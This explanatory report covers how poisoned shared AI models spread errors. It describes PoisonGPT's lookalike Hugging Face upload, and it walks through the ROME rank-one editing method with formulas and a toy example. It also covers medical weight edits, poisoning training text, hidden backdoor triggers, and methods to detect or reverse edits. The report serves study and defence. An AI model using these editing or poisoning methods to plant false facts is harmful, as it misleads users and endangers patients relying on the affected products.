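# How errors from poisoned shared AI models reach the people who use them

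## How one shared model reaches many users

A shared AI model is one that many organisations download, access as a service or train together. Poisoning a model means deliberately changing its training data, training updates or weights so that it gives wrong or biased outputs. Someone who poisons a shared model can put the same false answer into many products at once, and the people who use those products may never learn that the products rely on the same model.

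Organisations share models mainly because training a large language model (a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) takes more data and computing power than most of them have. Privacy rules also often push hospitals towards a model that they can download and run on their own machines, according to Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.

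### From training data to decision

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct text more likely. No single weight holds a fact in readable form, so anyone who opens the file sees only numbers.

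A base model is a general-purpose model that others adapt for their own purposes. Some developers keep the model's weights private and sell access to the model. Others make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, usually on a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models. Hugging Face is the largest hub.

Developers adapt a shared model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as answering a travel company's customers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed, and then loads alongside them. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. All of these methods start from the base model's weights, so an alteration in the base model can pass into the adapted copy.

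A company then builds the copy into a product, adding written instructions, access to documents and a screen to type into. Finally, a person or another program uses the output to make a decision. This is called decision support. Tampering can happen at almost any step before the output is used.

| Stage | How tampering can enter |
|---|---|
| Training data | Someone plants false or rigged text where the developer will collect it |
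| Base model | An insider or intruder interferes with the training run or edits the finished weights |
| Joint training | A participant in federated learning, where members send model updates and keep their data, sends a poisoned update |
| Model hub | Someone uploads an altered copy under a plausible name, or hides instructions or code in the model's files |
| Adapted copy | Whoever supplies the fine-tuning data or the adapter poisons it |
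| Product | Someone changes the instructions or documents that the model receives |
| User and decision | The error either stops here or becomes an action |

The attacker faces a trade-off between reach and durability. Text planted in the training data of a popular base model can affect every model built from that base, but the effect has to survive all later training. A poisoned adapter usually goes through little further training, but it reaches only the people who load it.

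Poisoned models also differ in who receives the false answer. Some give it to everyone who asks, such as a model that states the wrong maximum dose of a drug whenever it is asked about that drug. Others have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, a word, pattern or condition chosen by the attacker. A backdoored model might give the correct dose to nearly everyone and the wrong one only when the question contains a certain phrase. A tester who asks about the drug will catch the first kind of error but will miss the second unless the question happens to contain the phrase. This concealment also limits the attack, because the backdoor does no harm until someone supplies the trigger, knowingly or not.

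Ordinary quality tests are a weak defence in both cases because they sample a model's general ability and may not cover the altered content. Goh and colleagues add that once such a model is in clinical use, staff may mistake its errors for an attack on the running system and look for the cause in the wrong place.

### How many models descend from a few

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the parent models that uploaders had listed. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with eighteen direct offspring, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen had descendants, yet the tree grew to 146 derived models over five generations. Some other lines ran to nearly forty generations.

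The study doesn't give the overall share held by the most popular base models, but its counts allow a rough measure of concentration. It found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. The average fine-tuned model therefore had about 1,250 siblings (twice 119.8 million, since each pair includes two models, divided by 191,072). A few very large groups of siblings raise that average, and many models have no siblings. By the same counts, about one fine-tuned model in five had a parent that was itself fine-tuned. The counts cover every kind of model, not only those that produce text. FLUX.1-dev, the model with the most direct offspring, generates images.

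Many uploaded models have hardly any users, so downloads are a useful second measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, attributed 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models that had gone through a further round of general training, and 4% to quantized copies. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation accounted for 7%. Meta reported in March 2025 that its Llama family of base models had passed one billion downloads. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* as a sign of how normal open-weight release had become. A year later, the largest family on Hugging Face was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

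All of these indicators are incomplete. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model privately, so, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, no central source has complete data. Documentation also gets shorter with each generation of models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Their family trees also leave out any model whose uploader didn't record a parent.

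On November 20, 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen described a model that is "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", with no disclosure of where it came from. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the companies' own figures. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, including one that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and another that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger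 system, would take six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

These figures show how far a shared model can reach, but they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with Qwen or Moonshot's models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks and considers hard-to-detect security problems a worry with any AI system, wherever it was made. Uren also notes that DoorDash checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the file. This check can detect that a file was swapped or edited after its publisher computed the hash, but it cannot detect poison that was already in the weights.

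### Expected harm as a product

How much harm a tampered model does depends on several things that have little to do with one another, and a simple multiplication keeps them apart:

expected wrong decisions = queries × share touching the altered content × chance that the alteration survives adaptation × chance that the model then errs × chance that the user acts on the error

In a hypothetical case, 200 products use one poisoned base model and each receives 10,000 queries a day, for a total of 2 million. If 0.1% of those queries involve the altered content, that is 2,000 queries. If the alteration survives adaptation half the time, 1,000 of them reach a model that still carries it. If such a model answers 80% of these wrongly, users receive 800 false answers, and if they act on 30% of those, they make 240 wrong decisions a day.

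These numbers look harmless to any one company. Each product gives on average four false answers in 10,000, which a support team could easily mistake for the ordinary errors of language models. The total is large only because 200 products share the model, and the attacker did no extra work to reach each additional one.

Halving any one of these factors halves the harm, so each is also a place to intervene. With a backdoor, the second factor becomes the share of queries that contain the trigger. That share may be tiny, or an attacker who can insert the trigger into the right queries may control it. Each case below measures only one or two of the factors.

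The formula counts wrong decisions without regard to their severity, so a bad restaurant tip counts as much as a bad prescription. It also includes errors that the model would have made without the poison. To subtract those, researchers use a clean control, a model trained in the same way but without the poison. Multiplying averages is also exact only if the factors vary independently from product to product, and they may well not. A medical product receives more questions about drug doses than a travel product does, but its developer has probably also fine-tuned it on medical text, which may have overwritten the false dose. In that case the formula overstates the number of wrong decisions.

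### Why errors with a common origin coincide

Economists and computer scientists were studying shared algorithms before anyone applied the idea to poisoning. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every field holds the same variety. More surprisingly, the paper finds that sharing an algorithm can cause harm even without a shock comparable to a disease.

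In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor who sells the same list to both. The researchers proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always a level of accuracy for the vendor's list at which each firm does better by buying it, whatever the other firm does, but both would hire better people on average if they both kept their own evaluators.

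Part of the proof is about the value of a second opinion. Suppose the first firm has hired the top candidate on a ranking σ. If the second firm uses σ as well, it gets that list's second choice. If it draws a fresh ranking π of equal accuracy, it gets π's first choice, unless that person has already gone. Write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the first and second candidates on the fresh list. The expected gain from using it is then

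E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where the last term equals 1 when the two lists disagree about the top candidate and 0 when they agree. All the gain comes from cases of disagreement. A copy of the first list never disagrees with it, so it adds nothing.

The theorem itself does not carry over to poisoned models, because it depends on firms competing for the same people, and two patients who ask about a drug are not competing for the answer. It is also unsettled how much harm monoculture does in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. That conclusion concerns the average quality of hires in one kind of market and does not address deliberate corruption of the common source. The point about disagreement holds in either case.

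Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails that person. They measure how far failures coincide by the ratio of the observed rate of systemic failure to the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In a hypothetical example, two products are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If they were wrong on exactly the same questions, both would be wrong on 5%, and the ratio would be 20. In either case, each product tested alone would be 95% accurate.

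Their experiments support the idea that sharing makes failures coincide, with some exceptions. Models trained for different tasks on records of the same people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same pool, although the error rates were almost identical. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. With images, models trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity faces had more coinciding failures than models adapted from a common base, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the base model's much broader training kept the adapted models from picking up the peculiarities of the face collection. With text, failures coincided most when the developer left the base model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Full fine-tuning reduced the overlap about as much as a light method that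 changed just 0.08% of the weights, so the share of weights that two products have in common is a poor guide to how many errors they share.

Unlike those natural errors, which had many small causes, a planted error has one cause, and its overlap between products depends on how much of the chain they share. In the invented example, a user might get the false dose from one product and check it with another. If both products run on the same adapted copy, the alteration has evidently survived in that copy, and the second product repeats the false dose with a probability of about 80%. If two companies adapted the same base model separately, and survival in one copy doesn't affect the odds of survival in the other, the probability is 50% times 80%, or 40%. A model with no poisoned ancestor might still get the dose wrong, but nothing would make it especially likely to give the same wrong dose. Whether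 models of separate origin can reliably check one another is a question for the discussion of scanning methods.

A user who gets the same dose from two products will trust it more, and the product names give little sign that the two may share a model. A programmer who compared Composer 2's answers with those of Moonshot's own model had no way of knowing that the two were related until an outside developer identified Composer 2's base model.

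## One false fact edited into an open model

In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to prove where a model came from, changed one fact in an open-weight language model and put the altered copy on Hugging Face. The original was GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe a school that unknowingly builds a history tutor on the altered copy. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the tutor names Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space. It answers most other questions normally.

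Huynh and Hardouin used a published editing program to rewrite one statement in the model. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the disguise depended on people misreading or mistyping the name.

They compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark (a standard test) of how models handle toxic statements about social groups. Accuracy differed by only 0.1%, and they concluded that a hub that screened uploads by benchmark score would have accepted both models. That is plausible, but ToxiGen could not have detected this edit because it has no questions about moon landings. A single question about Apollo 11 would have revealed it. The similar scores show only that the edit did little damage to an unrelated ability.

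Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done. By then the model had more than 40 downloads, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page had warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but had not mentioned the false fact. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the company's rules. She agreed that the origin of models and data is a key issue, and also described Mithril's framing as an advertisement. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, thought real harm unlikely. He was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded the model knew about the tampering and wanted to study it, and he doubted that anyone had left the "h" out of "EleutherAI" by accident.

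Lookalike names can apparently attract many more downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a fake version of an OpenAI release showed over 200,000 downloads in May 2026. The fake carried malware, not a false fact, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* attributes most of its likes to automated accounts.

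### How a rank-one edit works

The editing program used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores a fact, they first ran GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that it usually no longer gave the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If the right answer came back, that state evidently carried much of the fact.

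Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside each layer that processes one position in the text at a time.

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of that network, W, as a memory. The first half of the network turns the subject into a list of numbers called a key, k. Multiplying W by the key gives another list, the value v, which steers later layers towards facts about the subject. To rewrite a fact, the program needs the subject's key, k\*, and a value, v\*, that makes the model produce the new answer. It finds the key by running the subject through the model after 50 short random openings and averaging the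 results. It finds the value by search, adjusting the numbers until the new answer becomes likely while penalising any change in how the model completes "[subject] is a". The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the attacker wants and the value the matrix currently gives. C records how the keys of ordinary text overlap, and the researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. The update is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The division makes the new matrix turn k\* into exactly v\*. Of all the matrices that do so, this one disturbs the other stored associations least, measured by total squared error.

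In a toy version, each key and value has two numbers. Suppose the key for "first man on the moon" is (1, 0) and W turns it into the value (1, 0), which stands for Armstrong. The key for "first man in space" is (0, 1), and W turns it into (0, 1), which stands for Gagarin. W therefore has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so does C. The attacker wants the moon key to give (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so the update is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

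The moon key now gives (0, 1), which stands for Gagarin, and the space key still gives (0, 1). A reworded question about the moon landing might have the key (0.9, 0.1). The edit changes its value from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1), so the reworded question also gets the false answer, although nobody edited it separately.

Real keys overlap more than these do, so the formula needs C. If the space key were (0.6, 0.8), an update along the moon key alone would shift its value by 0.6 times the gap. When C is calculated from both keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the space key's value doesn't move. The correction is exact for two keys in two dimensions, but a real layer holds far more associations than its keys have dimensions, so some of them always move slightly.

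Editing a model takes little effort. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that public software libraries offer ready-made editing programs and that one example is enough to change a fact. They also report that MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, took less than three minutes to put ten facts into a seven-billion-weight Llama model. Model hubs, they note, don't verify the description of how an "improved" model was made. An attacker can therefore publish an edited model as a better version of a popular one, without relying on a misspelt name.

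### False facts in medical models

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, applied the same formula to medicine. They paired each of 1,025 biomedical facts with a false counterpart, such as the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar (it treats high blood sugar). They tested GPT-J, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Meditron-7B, a medical model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped write the 5,125 test prompts. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement.

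The attack changed about 1.1% of a model's weights, which is roughly the size of one matrix. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions of the matrix in GPT-J as 16,384 × 4,096, or about 67 million of the model's six billion weights.

After the edits, the correct completion became less likely and the false one much more likely, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. The falsehood also appeared in longer answers. In several contexts, an edited GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, stayed the same, so a check of general quality would not have revealed the edits.

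Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements around questions from the United States medical licensing exam and compared the original Llama-3 8B with an edited version. The two gave different answers 36.0% of the time. This figure counts all differences, including those on questions the original model got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many answers the attack made wrong. Because the researchers fitted the false statements to the exam questions, a doctor's ordinary queries would probably involve the altered content much less often.

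The paper states that such edits can carry over to every model fine-tuned from the edited base, but it reports no experiment that tested this by editing a base model, fine-tuning it and then checking for the false fact. Meditron is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, but the researchers edited Meditron itself. They tested "persistence" within one conversation by asking about the false fact at the start, changing the subject, and asking again at the end. Talking to a model doesn't alter its weights, so the edit could hardly have disappeared.

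### Edits in newer models

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME on versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with seven or eight billion weights. Right after the edit, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gave the false answer about 99% of the time, and Mistral gave it 87% of the time. The edits were less precise than PoisonGPT suggests. The false answer appeared only 54% to 58% of the time on closely related questions, such as those using another name for the same subject. The edits should have left unrelated answers unchanged, but only 41% to 50% of them stayed the same.

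In a separate test, editing five false facts into Llama 3 one after another changed its scores on four standard benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.3 percentage points. This is compatible with the earlier result because a benchmark score can hold steady while many individual answers change, and because the benchmark questions cover other things. The two results suggest that testers are more likely to detect such an edit by comparing the edited model's answers with the original's, question by question, than by comparing total scores.

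The edited Llama 3 also often failed to apply the false facts in questions that take several steps. Suppose an edit changes a person's country of citizenship, and a user asks who leads that person's country. The model recalled the false facts every time when asked directly, but it reached the conclusions that followed from them in only 21% of the multi-step questions. A user who asks follow-up questions may therefore get answers that contradict each other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that edits succeed less often when people phrase questions naturally, the model answers at length, or an editor makes many edits in sequence.

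Models that write out their reasoning before answering may be harder to edit. According to *CRANE* (2026), editing methods designed for models that answer directly fail in three ways on reasoning models that handle both images and text. Researchers had missed these failures because the usual tests don't examine the reasoning. The failures hinder attackers as well as developers who want to update a fact. Editing does work on at least one newer design, the diffusion language model, which fills in masked words across a passage instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edited versions of two such models, LLaDA and Dream, stayed within 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points of the originals on average across six benchmarks.

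Nearly all the weight edits described here were made to models with fewer than ten billion weights, and Han and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger ones. Mao and colleagues also report high success on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but for those models they put the false facts in the prompt instead of editing the weights.

### What fine-tuning does to an edit

Wen and Zhang (2025) ran the experiment missing from the medical study in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned the edited models in four ways, and compared the edits with 100 facts that the model had learned in its original training. They removed fine-tuning text that shared important words with the facts, so that the new data could neither correct nor reinforce them.

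Edited facts faded faster than original ones. About 80% of the original facts survived the edit, and about 80% remained after fine-tuning. ROME's edits did worse than most other methods' edits when the fine-tuning data was ordinary web text, movie reviews to classify, or instructions with answers. They did best when the new data had the same form as the edit, a short statement linking a subject to an object. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, gave similar results when fine-tuned on instructions.

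In one of their examples, fine-tuning removed a false edit without restoring the correct answer. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", at a probability of 0.258. After a ROME edit, it gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. Less than half a pass through the fine-tuning data reduced that to 0.297, and after two passes "Apple" was no longer among the top three answers. "Microsoft" did not return either, and the top answer was "Intel", at 0.247. Across all 50 facts, the model seldom returned to the correct answer and usually gave another word of the same kind.

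This example is a reason to keep the alteration's survival and a wrong answer as separate factors in the product formula given earlier. Fine-tuning can stop an attacker from promoting Apple and still leave the user with a wrong answer. If the answer is a drug dose, a random error may be little better for the user than one the attacker chose.

Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They tested the editing methods MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, but not ROME, and usually made between 100 and 10,000 edits at once. On a question-answering test that required the model to produce the false answer, fine-tuning lowered the success of the edits by an average of 16% in GPT-J, 40% in Llama 2 and 41% in GPT2-XL. GPT-J, the model that Mithril altered, kept its edits best. In the worst case they highlight for GPT-J,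 about a quarter of the edits that had worked stopped working.

If we take survival to mean how much of the edits' success remains, these averages put it at about 59% to 84%, somewhat above the one half assumed in the earlier hypothetical calculation. The individual results varied widely. Training an adapter with LoRA, a common method, cut the success of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 from 93% to 50%. Full fine-tuning removed more edits on average than adapters did, but it barely affected many of the edits in GPT-J. Edits that inserted common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than those that inserted rare ones. These results don't show how long a single MEMIT or ROME edit would last in a large model that a company has trained heavily for its own purposes.

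The choice of which layers to fine-tune also matters, though the two studies partly disagree about its effect. Wen and Zhang found that edits in an early layer of GPT-2 XL survived about as well as original facts when they fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth of the model's 48. A developer who freezes the early layers to save computing power could therefore preserve a planted fact without meaning to. Cheng and colleagues, working with many edits in Llama 2, found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer. They suggest that each trained layer then changes more, which upsets the coordination between layers that the edits depend on. Training only the edited layers removed the most. In one test with 100 edits, this reduced edit success to 66%, compared with 98% when they trained every layer, but the model's score on its new task dropped from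 about 82 to 65. A developer using this as a defence would also need to know which layers the attacker had edited.

These results concern facts that appear whenever someone asks about the subject. Behaviour tied to a trigger can last longer under fine-tuning, as described in the section on hidden triggers.

### Finding and reversing an edit

An edit like the one in PoisonGPT is easy to find for someone who has the original weights. Subtracting them from the edited weights leaves zeros everywhere except in one matrix, where the difference has rank one. Fine-tuning the edited model hides this pattern because it changes many matrices, and a hospital that downloads a fine-tuned model may not know exactly which base model it came from.

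Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, therefore worked without the original matrix. They edited models hundreds of times and trained another part of each model to decode the false answer from the edited matrix. This decoder recovered the false answer from 99% of new edits to GPT2-XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. For kinds of fact absent from the training, the rate for Qwen2.5 was 87%. An investigator who recovers "Gagarin" still has to work out which question produces it, but has far fewer questions to try.

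The reversal method relies on the strength of ROME's update. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength. ROME's update is a strong rank-one piece, so it tends to appear near the top of that order. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the top pieces.

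To undo the edit, Youssef and colleagues deleted its strongest pieces. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original output for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and just under 63% in Qwen2.5. It removed the false answer more often than it restored the original. In Llama 3, with the 15 strongest pieces deleted, the false answer remained in about 6% of cases, so the model gave neither answer in about one case in seven. The deletions did not hurt scores on six general tests.

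The same operation can flag a suspicious matrix. The researchers deleted between zero and 15 pieces and ran the model on random Wikipedia text. An unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, while an edited one produced 2.46. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 (1.36 unedited, 1.84 edited), so any single verdict would be less certain.

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a classifier that accurately detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL, but found that such detectors need training for each editing method and do poorly on those they weren't trained on. They also describe weight edits as hard to reverse without the original model. The 2025 results count against that claim for ROME, at least in the models tested, but the drop from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5 supports their general caution. An attacker who knows about the method could also look for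 a weaker edit that doesn't stand out among the top pieces.

Deleting the strongest pieces can also remove legitimate corrections, because developers use the same editing methods to update outdated facts. For example, if a model's publisher had replaced a former chancellor's name with the new chancellor's, a blanket reversal would undo this correction along with the attacker's edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to reverse only chosen edits while preserving the others.

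## False medical claims planted in training text

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still influence what the model learns by publishing false text where developers collect training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made a model more likely to give harmful answers.

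Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile's many sources by how easily an outsider could add false text if someone compiled the collection again. They classed PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical papers, as stable. The vulnerable sources included Common Crawl, a very large copy of the open web, and sites such as GitHub and StackExchange. Most of The Pile's mentions of medical terms come from PubMed, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl.

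### The models and their harmful answers

The researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, according to TechSpot. In each field, the researchers attacked ten topics and left the other ten alone for comparison. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 5,000 fake articles on each attacked topic. The articles read like research papers but gave advice contrary to accepted medicine. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, mentions a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

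The team then trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion weights. One was a clean control, and the other six covered the three fields at two doses, with fake articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens (words and word fragments). To test lower doses, the team also trained models with four billion weights on about 105 billion tokens. The team inserted the fake articles directly into its own training runs, so the experiment doesn't show that text posted on the web would have reached a developer.

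The researchers had each model continue short openings about a topic's symptoms, risks or treatment. In a blinded review, clinicians read hundreds of these passages and marked the harmful ones. At the two higher doses, the poisoned models produced more misinformation on the attacked topics. TechSpot reports that they also produced more harmful text on medical topics that the fake articles had not targeted. In the product formula, the share of queries touching the altered content may therefore be larger than the attacker's choice of topics suggests.

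At the lowest dose, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. This "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers were wrong at this dose. The increase must be in percentage points, because a review of a few hundred passages could not detect a relative rise as small as from 7.0% to 7.3%. If both figures come from the same test, the clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time.

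The evidence for an effect at 0.001% is fairly weak. The physician Carew gives the p-value as 0.038, so a difference this large would turn up by chance in about 4% of such comparisons even if the poison did nothing. Carew also points out that the researchers tested only one dataset. A harmful passage would harm a patient only if someone acted on it.

### Why the medical benchmarks missed the damage

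The poisoned models did about as well as the clean control on five medical benchmarks. MedQA has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA has 4,183 from entrance exams. PubMedQA has 500 yes, no or maybe questions about research papers. The other two are the medical parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 272 and 265 questions.

These tests had little chance of finding the poison. MedMCQA alone covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, and the attacker targeted only ten in each poisoned model. The testing program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model never writes the free text in which the clinicians found the harm. In PubMedQA, the model also receives the paper's abstract with the question. A score of 50% on 272 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance variation could hide a small loss.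 Models this small also probably guess at most exam questions, which leaves little knowledge for the poison to remove.

Goh and colleagues recommend newer benchmarks that test clinical reasoning, such as OpenAI's HealthBench and Stanford's MedHELM. They argue that manipulated logic is more likely to surface when a model has to work through a complicated case, but they cite no experiment that shows this for a poisoned model. The edited Llama 3 described earlier often failed to apply its false facts in multi-step questions, so a reasoning test could miss a falsehood that a plain question would reveal. Goh and colleagues also advise hospitals to test a model on cases like those their own departments see. This seems more promising, because it at least directs the questions to the topics staff will rely on it for.

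### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried three ways of repairing a poisoned model: instructing it to follow the best medical evidence, adding a relevant PubMed abstract to each prompt, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that these tests were rough. They had not trained the models to follow instructions, so the first method was unlikely to help.

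They had more success with leaving the model alone and checking its output. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets: two concepts and the relation between them, such as "insulin, may treat, diabetes". It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and rewrites its medical claims as triplets.
2. A small language model called MedCPT converts the terms into lists of numbers, and the program finds the closest terms in the graph. "Lung cancer" in an answer can then match "lung carcinoma" in the graph. If an exact match exists, the program uses that.
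3. The program looks for the triplet in BIOS, a graph compiled automatically from PubMed. The researchers used a reduced version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.
4. If the claim is negative, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches the triplet "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no such triplet, so the negative claim passes.
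5. The program flags the answer if it contains a claim that the graph doesn't support.

Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the size of the test as 1,000 passages. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, a measure known as recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, which is its precision. The F1 score combines the two:

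F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The check's F1 of 85.7% leaves out the harmless passages it correctly let through. Alber and colleagues also report that it judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. Combined with the share of harmful passages it caught, about 92%, these figures imply that about 714 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful and 286 were harmless. The check flagged about 656 of the harmful passages and about 161 of the harmless ones, so more than half of the harmless passages set off a false alarm. A program that flagged every passage in the same test would have had an F1 of about 83%.

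False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, roughly the rate in the lowest-dose model, and the check performed as it did in the test, it would catch 64 of the 70 but also flag about 520 of the 930 harmless answers. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, and staff would probably start to ignore the flags.

Many of these alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, because the check treats any claim it cannot find as false. A correct statement about a new drug would fail until someone added the drug to the graph. The researchers also tried UMLS, a larger medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, but it contained only about 11% of the true relations they looked for. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. In a separate test, they ran the check on triplets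 from BIOS itself, some scrambled to make them false, and F1 rose to 99.3%. The lookup therefore works well for claims the graph covers. It does less well on real text, where GPT-4 has to extract the claims and the graph may not contain them.

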